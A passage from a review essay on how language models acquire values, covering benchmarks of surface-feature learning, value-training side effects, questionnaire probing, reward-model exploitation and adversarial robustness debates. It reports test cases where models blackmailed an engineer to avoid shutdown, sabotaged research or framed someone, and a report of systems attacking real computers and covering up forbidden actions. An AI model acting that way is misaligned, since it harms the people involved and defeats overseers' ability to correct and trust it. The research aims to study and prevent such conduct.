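A model scores 1 if it follows only the value, 0 if it follows only the surface feature, and 0.5 if it guesses. The fixed-target image dataset paired the visible animal with a faint pattern in the same way.

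Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the rate was 0.30. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason before answering and telling them outright to follow the underlying value:

| Model, from highest to lowest standard score | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
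| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Every score was below chance. In three of five comparisons between models of the same family, the smaller model scored higher, so size did not help. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

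The score measures a leaning toward one rule, not an error, because the examples support both rules equally well. Calling the surface rule wrong requires an outside judgement that people care more about harm than about whether software adapts to them. Most people would agree, but the study's human checks did not test this. In one check, participants who were told which value a user held picked the matching option 91% of the time. Language models also did well when they were told which values the options reflected. The models could therefore recognise the values in the text, but they rarely inferred that a value had guided the choices.

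The wording of the items may be part of the reason. An option that "actively adjusts its analytical approach based on user interactions" states its surface feature plainly, while the harm it avoids is vaguer. The rate was highest for tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42), and models did better with values they rated as distinctive. When models reasoned first, their explanations often mentioned the surface features, and the average rate fell to 0.25. The benchmark may therefore measure how conspicuous a cue is as well as how deep it is. But real choices have the same problem, since a directory lists a doctor's specialty but not their willingness to explain.

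Pairs of models also agreed on 74% of answers on average, whereas two models that each picked the value at random 30% of the time would agree on only 58%. So a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake about a user, as separately trained image networks often share their errors.

### From a prompt to a training run

The model's parameters don't change during this test. The model reads some of a user's choices and predicts the next one, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence about what the model itself would do. A model that is scrupulous about avoiding harm could still mistakenly conclude that the user likes adaptive software.

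Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the test reveals biases that models acquired in training and apply to new data. They also point out that people use models as assistants without retraining them. The test is direct evidence about such an assistant, because its job is to learn about its user from a record of choices. The test is much weaker evidence about values fixed by training, because training moves a network's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and this need not favour the same cues as reading a prompt does.

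Reward models trained on real comparisons came to overrate jargon, which gives some independent reason to expect a similar result. The benchmark is harsher than those data in one respect, because its surface feature predicts every choice. In ordinary data, some choices would go against the feature, and a model could learn from them. The obvious experiment is to fine-tune a model on the paired choices and then separate the value from the surface feature, as Ilyas and colleagues did with images. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave this for future work.

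### How training on one value changes others

Training a model on one value may change its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues set out to measure such side effects across many values and to predict them before training.

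Researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave. They trained copies of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value each. One method used 4,000 pairs of answers per value. In each pair, one answer reflected the value better than the other. Public data contained enough of these pairs for only 49 of the values. The other method trained the models to imitate answers that followed the value.

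To see what had changed, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the score for how well a model's actions fit some value before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ the score afterwards. The effect of training on value v₁ on value v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

If training on honesty raises the score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1, and G is 0.5. If the score drops to 0.3, G is −0.5. Because every scenario sets two values against each other, G mostly measures which values a model puts first. A model that sacrificed fairness only for something more urgent could still score low.

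The researchers then tried to predict these numbers. The simplest method was to compare the written descriptions of two values, using a standard program that turns sentences into vectors. A better method used a model's activations. They found a direction for each value, as others had for refusal, by comparing activations on answers that supported the value with activations on answers that opposed it. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of directions.

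The similarity of the activations had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the training effects, compared with only 0.05 for the similarity of the descriptions. The highest correlation any similarity measure could reach was about 0.89, because training on one value can affect another more than the reverse, whereas a similarity is the same in both directions. A correlation of 0.45 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in rank unexplained. Since the similarity of the descriptions was almost uncorrelated with the training effects, someone who reads a list of values will have little idea which of them training will move together.

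The sentence program did much better when the researchers gave it example answers instead of descriptions, though not as well as activations. The activations may therefore capture the style of the answers rather than their values. For example, answers that support caution and answers that support respect for third parties may both be long, hedged and polite. If so, their directions would be similar, and training on one set would also make answers resemble the other, even if the two values had little in common. Researchers cannot tell from the correlation whether the two sets share a value or only a style, but they could check by running a test like Ashkinaze's on the trained models, with style and value separated.

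Whatever the directions contain, they seem to be similar across models. When Liu and colleagues listed the similarities between all pairs of values for each trained starting point, the lists from different models and training methods correlated at 0.84 on average. They also took 266 values that an earlier study had collected from conversations with Claude and sorted them into four groups by the similarity of their directions. The groups roughly cover care for the user, rigour, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. This grouping matched the training effects 2.61 standard deviations better than random groupings did, compared with 0.95 for a grouping by written descriptions and 1.62 for a language model's sorting of values into categories from human psychology. A side effect found in one model may therefore be a fair guide to side effects in another.

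### Lists that hold together

Developers train in many values at once, and some lists may be easier to keep to than others. Liu and colleagues define the coherence of an alignment target, the list of values that developers try to train into a model, as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its values:

coherence = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

where eᵢ is the direction for value i. Take a list of honesty, accuracy and kindness, and suppose the cosines are 0.6 for honesty and accuracy, 0.2 for honesty and kindness, and 0.1 for accuracy and kindness. The coherence is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3. If the developers replace kindness with objectivity, which has a cosine of 0.5 with honesty and 0.7 with accuracy, it rises to 0.6.

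The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 64 lists of six values each, chosen to cover a wide range of coherence. They gave each trained model scenarios that tested its list, then repeated the ones where it acted as intended. In the repeats, they inserted a message in which the model appeared to have already acted against the list, followed by a neutral reply from the user. A model is robust if it then returns to its values and fragile if it carries on from the inserted message.

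Models trained on more coherent lists held to them more often. The rank correlation was 0.43 when coherence was calculated from activations and 0.12 when it was calculated from written descriptions, though the second result could easily be chance. With only 64 lists, a rough calculation puts the first correlation between about 0.2 and 0.6 and the second between about −0.1 and 0.4. These ranges overlap, so the advantage of activations over descriptions is less certain here than for the effects of single values.

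It is tempting to conclude that compatible values support one another, as honesty might support accuracy. There is a duller explanation. Suppose training on each value pushes the model one unit along that value's direction. The average push from six values with coherence c then has length

√((1 + 5c) / 6)

which is 0.41 when c = 0 and 0.82 when c = 0.6. A coherent list would then push the model twice as far in one direction with the same amount of data, because it comes close to asking for the same thing six times. To separate the explanations, researchers could train a model on one value with as much data as the six-value lists received. If it held up just as well, mutual support would have little to do with it.

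The kinds of values on a list may also matter. If values about accuracy happen to be both similar to one another and easy to maintain, lists full of them will look coherent and robust without one causing the other. The experiment used one model of modest size and one kind of pressure, and nobody optimised the inserted message to mislead. Qi and colleagues' work on refusal suggests that models are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure if training has mainly changed how their answers begin.

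Developers also shouldn't choose values for their coherence alone, since a list of vices could be perfectly coherent. People want an adviser to be both honest and kind largely because honesty and kindness sometimes conflict. Values without such conflicts might be easier to train into a model, but they might make the model worse to live with.

### Preferences that change a model's confidence

Training a preference can also affect behaviour unrelated to values. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studied an internal signal in Qwen3-8B that it calls value, in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the current course is to succeed. Preference training shifts this signal, although it is not a moral value.

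They found the signal with 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph contains a moment at which it satisfies the rule. The axis is

v = average over conversations of (mean activation after that moment − mean activation before it)

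The same direction also tracked confidence in other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activations were further along it when the model later said its answer was correct, and they dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering the model up this direction made it reconsider less and explain its code less, while steering it down had the opposite effect.

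The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over a few others. The training never mentioned confidence. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the researchers placed the word in ordinary sentences, its score rose roughly 25 times as much as those of control words.

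The preference then affected the models' programming. When the researchers asked a trained model to use its favourite word in variable names, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Control words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it. A person would regard this small change in variable names as irrelevant, but it altered how carefully a model explained unrelated work. The effect came from training that had succeeded by its own standard.

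The effect is modest, since another word still scored highest in nearly two-thirds of trials. Jiang and colleagues mostly studied one small model, and they built their axis from one kind of game, so the axis may reflect more than confidence. Raising an option's score in the user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. The axis therefore seems to reflect the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than its preference for the word. Nobody has yet tested whether training on more important preferences has the same effect, but if it does, a model could become less likely to check itself whenever it does something that training rewarded, even when the reward was a mistake.

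### Asking a model what it values

The easiest way to find out what a model has learned is to give it a questionnaire. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They varied details that should not matter. One version of the prompt started the model's answer with "Certainly! I would select option". Another began with an example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the labels, so that "Very important" became D instead of A, and replaced the letters with numbers.

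The researchers read the answers in three ways: from the probability of the option's letter, from the probability of the whole option, and from text the model wrote. With all three methods, these changes altered the answers often enough that the researchers advise caution with results from mid-sized models, even when averaged over several prompts. Larger models were steadier. The measurement alone could change more than half of the answers from one model, Bloomz, depending on whether the researchers looked up the letter "A" with or without a space before it. The model's vocabulary treats these as two different items.

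In a sense these are adversarial examples that nobody had to search for, because a person would regard the altered question as the same one. But they are weak evidence that the models' values are fragile, since a model with a settled view about family could still favour whichever option comes first. The questionnaires did measure something real, as adding a country to the prompt moved nearly all the models' answers closer to those of people there.

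A more serious problem is that the answers poorly predicted how the models judged specific situations. Shen and colleagues wrote everyday scenarios for each question, such as a spouse suggesting that elderly parents move in, and asked the models to rate two actions that reflect opposite values. In most cases, the correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings was only 0.1 to 0.3. The models rated the actions but did not carry any out, so even this compares one kind of opinion with another. Together with the finding that written descriptions failed to predict the effects of training, this suggests that developers learn more from what a model does in a situation than from how they or the model would describe a value.

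### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Written principles could still help if a model learns to apply them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues examined this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after Claude models behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model working through a company's email learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut the model down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Two other tests gave models the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

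Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while in the tests it acted on its own. Good behaviour in the training data therefore nearly always came with the chat format. In the new setting, they argue, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

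The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a temptation like those in the tests and did not give in. This lowered the average rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. In the new answers, the assistant still resisted the temptation but usually also explained why giving in would be wrong. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

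A quite different dataset, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, did as well with 3 million tokens, even though the model never has to resist a temptation itself. This dataset also did best on a broader automated audit, on which the test-like cases had brought no real improvement. Anthropic's released models show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from those cases than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

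This fits the problem with ambiguous choices. A transcript in which the assistant quietly ignores the affair is consistent with many rules, such as "do not coerce people", "stick to the assigned task" or "do not use gossip from emails". If the assistant explains its choice, the explanation rules out most of them. The evidence does not quite isolate the effect of reasons, though. In the advice dataset, a final step had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, which may have improved the answers in many ways besides their reasons. Without that step the rate was 19%, so the subject matter alone had very little effect. A sharper experiment would keep the actions, length and tone fixed, and change only whether the stated reason supports the action.

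The researchers also trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of these documents were written to resemble the tests. In a smaller model, the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, which is some evidence that they had not just memorised it.

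The values these models learned may still be tied to the name Claude. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. If good conduct depends partly on the name, the name is another surface feature that training has not fully separated from the values.

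Varying such surface details helps, even when the variation looks pointless. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training chats containing harmful requests, added irrelevant tools, and wrote more varied background instructions. Models trained on a mixture that included these chats improved faster on the tests. A rule that applies to a chat both with and without tools cannot depend on the absence of tools.

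Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His assessment is a judgement from experience rather than the result of one experiment, but it concerns newer models and real incidents, while Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested older models in three kinds of fictional scenario.

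Repairs to known failures seem to generalize better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to fix and could measure their progress. Training may generalize well to new instances of a failure that developers have already described, but poorly to failures nobody has described yet. That would be consistent with both findings, and with Kutasov's study, where test-like cases suppressed blackmail but did little for behaviour elsewhere.

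## Whether learned values must withstand deliberate search

Developers can train a model against the failures they know about, but nobody can list every situation in which its values might go wrong. How much the remaining errors matter depends on whether a person or a system searches for them. Ordinary users will come across only a few. A system that chooses among millions of possible plans could find many more, even if nobody built it to look for them.

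### From a wrong boundary to a bad plan

The worry rests on three premises: training leaves errors in what a model learns, strong optimisation finds such errors, and a capable AI system optimises strongly. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis links these premises to alignment by pointing out that an AI needs a concept of the right thing before it can do the right thing, though the concept alone is not enough.

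The experiments on images, Go programs and reward models support the first premise well. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the same weakness as a basic way for alignment to fail. A model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when the inputs change or someone supplies a worst-case prompt.

A simple calculation shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose a model judges plans and wrongly gives top marks to one in a million. Someone who shows it ten plans has a 0.001% chance of including such a plan. A program that generates ten million plans has a 99.995% chance of including at least one, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Because the program keeps the plan with the highest score, it will choose a misjudged plan if one outscores all the good ones.

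The third premise is less certain because it depends on the system's design. A chatbot that writes a single reply does not compare millions of plans, although its training has already favoured some kinds of reply over many others. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks that any system able to do very useful things must somehow select strongly among possible actions, whatever happens inside it.

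The argument also holds only if the misjudged plan is harmful. A policy that exploits a reward model usually produces flattery or gibberish, which people can throw away. An error is much more dangerous if the system can act on it before anyone notices.

### Faces with nostrils

Early writers on alignment often feared instead that developers would leave something out. Davis gives the example of a powerful agent that values experience but has nothing like boredom. It might fill the universe with repetitions of the experience it rates most highly. Anyone writing down human values by hand could easily make an omission like this.

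Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, points out that image generators have no trouble with faces. A network trained on photographs includes the nostrils, which a programmer writing rules for drawing a face might forget. Language models also learn the usual order of English adjectives, as in "a lovely little old house", although nobody programs the rule into them. If a network can learn values as easily as it learns faces, there is much less reason to fear leaving something out.

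But this evidence comes from typical samples. An image generator draws pictures that resemble its training data, where nearly all faces have nostrils. GoogLeNet would also have passed a test that used only typical photographs of pandas. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan, however, may choose an extreme one that is far from anything in training.

A harder test would be to search for the picture that a network scores most highly as a face and ask people what they see. Grace's point is a good answer to the claim that human values are too intricate to learn, but without such a test it doesn't show that learned values would withstand a search. It suggests a cautious design, in which a system acts as a typical person would instead of choosing whatever scores highest.

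### The 2018 disagreement

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the question while debating Christiano's plan to have trained AI assistants help people supervise more capable systems. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but break the intended labelling. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive method without such errors by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with machine learning. He supported the research, and said he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it. But he thought that no amount of computing power the universe could supply would remove the errors on its own.

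Yudkowsky also doubted that a stronger learning method would help. Gradient descent is too simple to have aims of its own, but a method powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thinking exactly from labelled examples alone might have some.

Christiano guessed that robustness mainly requires more capacity. The smallest network that classifies every altered picture correctly is bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, so it also needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

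He also denied that safety requires an exact boundary. On his view, a model has to avoid irrecoverable failures, and it can keep a wide margin around them by also rejecting many acceptable actions. Developers can also train the model on the strange inputs it meets in use. Another participant objected that a margin is hard to keep when people want an AI to do something as large as preventing a nuclear war. Avoiding catastrophe is then part of every decision, and many small decisions could be wrong in the same direction.

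Redwood Research's injury classifier was a small test of a wide safety margin. It rejected many harmless passages to be safe, but a researcher still got a description of a graphic death past it. The margin did not make up for the classifier's weaknesses, though a better classifier might have caught the passage.

Yudkowsky's forecast about timing has held so far. Companies are openly trying to build AGI, and a search can still find gibberish that a leading reward model scores above GPT-5's answers. His stronger claim, that no feasible amount of computing power would be enough, is still untested. Christiano's prediction is also hard to test, because a failed defence may only show that the model had too little capacity or data. The spam classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained give his prediction some support, since the attacker's advantage shrank, but did not disappear, as the models grew.

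### Fixable errors or treated symptoms

In 2024 Davis, who warned that he was no expert, concluded that the errors might be fixable after all. His main evidence was a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks also change what people see. He thought this suggested that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove them.

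Adam Gleave and colleagues were less hopeful a year earlier in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI became powerful enough to transform society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. They set a lenient standard, counting the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

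Their hope for a later solution comes partly from cryptography. For decades, people kept breaking each other's ciphers, and an American standard from 1975 was broken in 1999. Its replacement, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when they wrote. Defenders may eventually find a similarly secure method for machine learning, but they could need advanced AI to help find it, and the systems would remain vulnerable until then.

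Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, replied to Davis that adversarial training seems to treat symptoms. It teaches a network to rely less on certain features, but the network favoured those features because it learns differently from people, and that difference remains. Another commenter answered that scale reduces this difference. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape 96% of the time, and one very large vision model did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier model. Dai asked whether size had caused the improvement or researchers had been aiming for it. He added that a fix may come too late if it arrives ten years after the first transformative systems.

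Dai also doubts that values can be trained adversarially at all, because adversarial training needs a limit on the attacker and a correct label for every attacked input. For images, a perturbation budget provides both, since it keeps changes small enough that the original label stays correct. Nothing comparable exists for judging how good a situation is. The "attacker" is a powerful system rearranging the world, so nobody knows what limit to set, and even a small change can make a situation much worse, so the original label may no longer apply.

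Someone else in the discussion questioned whether a robust boundary always exists. Whether a business plan will make money may depend on tiny details, so profitable plans may differ only slightly from unprofitable ones. The reply was that each plan still either makes money or doesn't, and that the worry is about a model that judges normal plans well and artificial ones badly. Both points can be true. If outcomes do depend on such fine details, even an excellent model will misjudge some plans that an adversary picks, and it would be wiser to limit the search than to keep trying to perfect the model.

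### Who does the searching

An error matters more if something in the system gains by finding it. Gleave and colleagues therefore distinguish the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. They rated several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit a helper, and how much incentive it would have to do so:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
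|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, strengthened by letting copies of the model consult one another | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

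These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are fairly clear. The incentive to fool the helper is highest when the helper's output is the training signal, as it is with a reward model. A model that imitates people gains little by fooling anything, though it also stops improving at around human ability. A model that consults copies of itself has a lot of information about their weaknesses, but it does better by avoiding questions that would confuse them. The danger is that one bad answer could spread to everything that depends on it.

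An audit doesn't directly reward the main system for passing. But if a model fails, developers will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon an expensive project. Each new attempt could produce a model that passes without being safe, so the developers unintentionally do some of the searching for such a model.

Gleave and colleagues worry less about errors in the main system. An AI with good values still has them after someone fools it, and it may be able to repair the weakness. But criminals or hostile governments would still be tempted to attack it.

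One reader objected that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not need a robust reward model, because only the final policy has to be good. If people keep judging the policy's latest answers, any exploit will show up among them, and the next version of the reward model can correct it. The reward model then only has to be right about the kinds of answers the current policy gives. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly makes training less efficient, because developers have to collect more human judgements.

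Gleave partly agreed, but thought the number of extra human judgements needed could be enormous. It might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one at a time. The reader also mentioned methods that train a policy directly on human choices, without a reward model. Gleave suspected that these would only hide the problem, and researchers later found overoptimisation in them too.

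They also disagreed about how dangerous the errors are. The reader expected that a policy exploiting its reward model would just do its job worse, which a company would notice and want to fix. Gleave feared that a period of mistaken rewards could give the policy a tendency to work against people's interests. Later corrections might remove that tendency, or they might only teach the policy to hide it.

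To avoid this, he suggested that after each round of training, developers ask people to judge the new policy's answers and use the judgements to correct the reward model. They would then return the policy to its state before the round and train it again, so that it never kept anything it had learned from mistaken rewards. This would be slow, but developers could use the slowdown to measure how much the lack of robustness hinders training. Researchers could also help settle the disagreement by comparing the resulting policy with one trained in the usual way and looking for harmful tendencies that only the second had kept.

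### An agent with no wish to fool itself

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a common design, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, unnecessarily creates a search for the grader's errors. If training succeeds in making the actor pursue high scores, it will pursue them by any route, including plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not manage to train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

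He illustrates his alternative with two schoolchildren. The first child cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he can get what he wants by misleading her. The second child cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before school, he predicts that he will daydream about it in maths class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compares plans to choose one, but a high rating is not his goal. He has a reason to avoid plans that only look like hard work, because they would fail by his own standards.

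Turner concedes that the second child can still make bad mistakes. After reading some popular neuroscience, he might ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. But he would have come across this error by accident, whereas the first child looks for errors because he benefits from them.

Shah replied that the comparison assumes the second child's values turned out right. Developers who want an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and later find that it has filled the universe with quartz. This agent is getting what it values, so it is not fooling itself. Another critic added that the agent might see a plan as a clever new idea when the developers would call it a loophole.

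Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as something that influences decisions in particular circumstances, so weakening one need not ruin everything the agent does. His answer seems right for small gaps, such as an agent that sometimes misses a chance to make more diamonds. It is less convincing when the agent values the wrong thing, since the agent will then pursue that thing with all its ability.

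A wide search can also select errors even if the agent has no motive to find them. Suppose an agent's estimates of its plans have independent, normally distributed errors that vary as much as true quality does, as in the simplest reward model described earlier. On average, it will overrate the best-looking of three plans by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the best-looking of a million by about 3.4. Half of the apparent gain is still real, so the errors do no great harm here. They become dangerous when very large errors are more common than very good plans, as seems to be true of some reward models when a search reaches gibberish.

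Turner's proposal therefore helps most if the agent also considers fewer plans. He recommends this, and says that a sensible agent would rule out large parts of the search and decline to think about things designed to manipulate it. Shah replies that something has to generate the shorter list of plans, and if that process already favours plans that look good for the wrong reasons, the agent will have the same problem before it compares any of them.

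### Errors in human values

The reader who thought only the final policy mattered assumed that people would recognise a bad answer. Dai doubts they will in unusual situations. Because human minds came from evolution, which has little foresight, he sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the problems found in machine learning.

Even an AI that tries to help people could do harm. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral ideas cannot adapt in time, or invent something far more addictive than social media. It might offer a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that tries to discover what people most want would, in effect, be searching for inputs on which people's values fail.

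Other AI systems might manipulate people on purpose. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has changed their mind, but it is much harder for a defender to tell manipulation from useful discussion. A person who avoided the risk by cutting off all contact would also stop learning from others.

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a quick judgement seems wrong. Dai agreed that this offers some protection. But intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as when people talk themselves into what they already want, and a persuasive bad argument misleads people through their reasoning. A commenter on Davis's essay observed that people cope with unfamiliar situations largely through experiment and discussion. Both take time, which a fast-moving AI might not allow.

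An error in a person's values is harder to define. Misclassifying the altered panda counts as an error because people can see that it is a panda, but nobody can judge human values from outside them. One of Dai's readers asked how a value system could be misaligned with itself.

Some apparent failures of value are mistakes about facts. Dai suggests that ineffective charities may exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much good a person is doing. Evidence about what the charity achieves would expose this error. In other cases a person's own judgements conflict, as when someone cannot stop playing a game they sincerely want to quit. Their considered judgement can then serve as the correct label. Christiano uses roughly this standard when he says that people behave badly on some inputs, as judged by an idealised version of themselves that they would endorse.

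That leaves situations so strange that reflection gives no stable answer, or gives answers that depend on which argument a person hears first. Dai thinks that human values behave almost randomly there, and that people have no more reason to follow the result than to follow a value that a cosmic ray had put into their heads. If he is right, these situations may have no correct answer, just as human comparisons don't determine a reward model's score for gibberish. A person would then be mistaken to act confidently on whatever answer they reached. Dai hopes that researchers can come to understand how philosophical reasoning works, and then use that understanding to correct human values and extend them to new situations.

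A model might seem good enough if its values are about as robust as a person's, since people already trust one another with great power despite being fallible. Gleave and colleagues note that some cult members have let others talk them out of their possessions, their freedom and even their lives.

People are safer because they are difficult to attack. Anyone with a copy of a model can compute gradients through it, or try a million arguments on it and erase its memory after each one, but nobody can do either to a person. A model that was exactly as easy to mislead as a person would therefore be less safe in practice than the person.

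A model trained on fallible human judgement learns people's mistakes and adds its own, and a search for highly rated plans can exploit either. Better training would remove only the errors that the model added. It might even make people's mistakes easier to find, because an accurate model of human judgement is a good tool for discovering what misleads people, just as robust networks were for human vision in experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. Developers who built a very accurate model of what people approve of would need to control who could search it and how hard.
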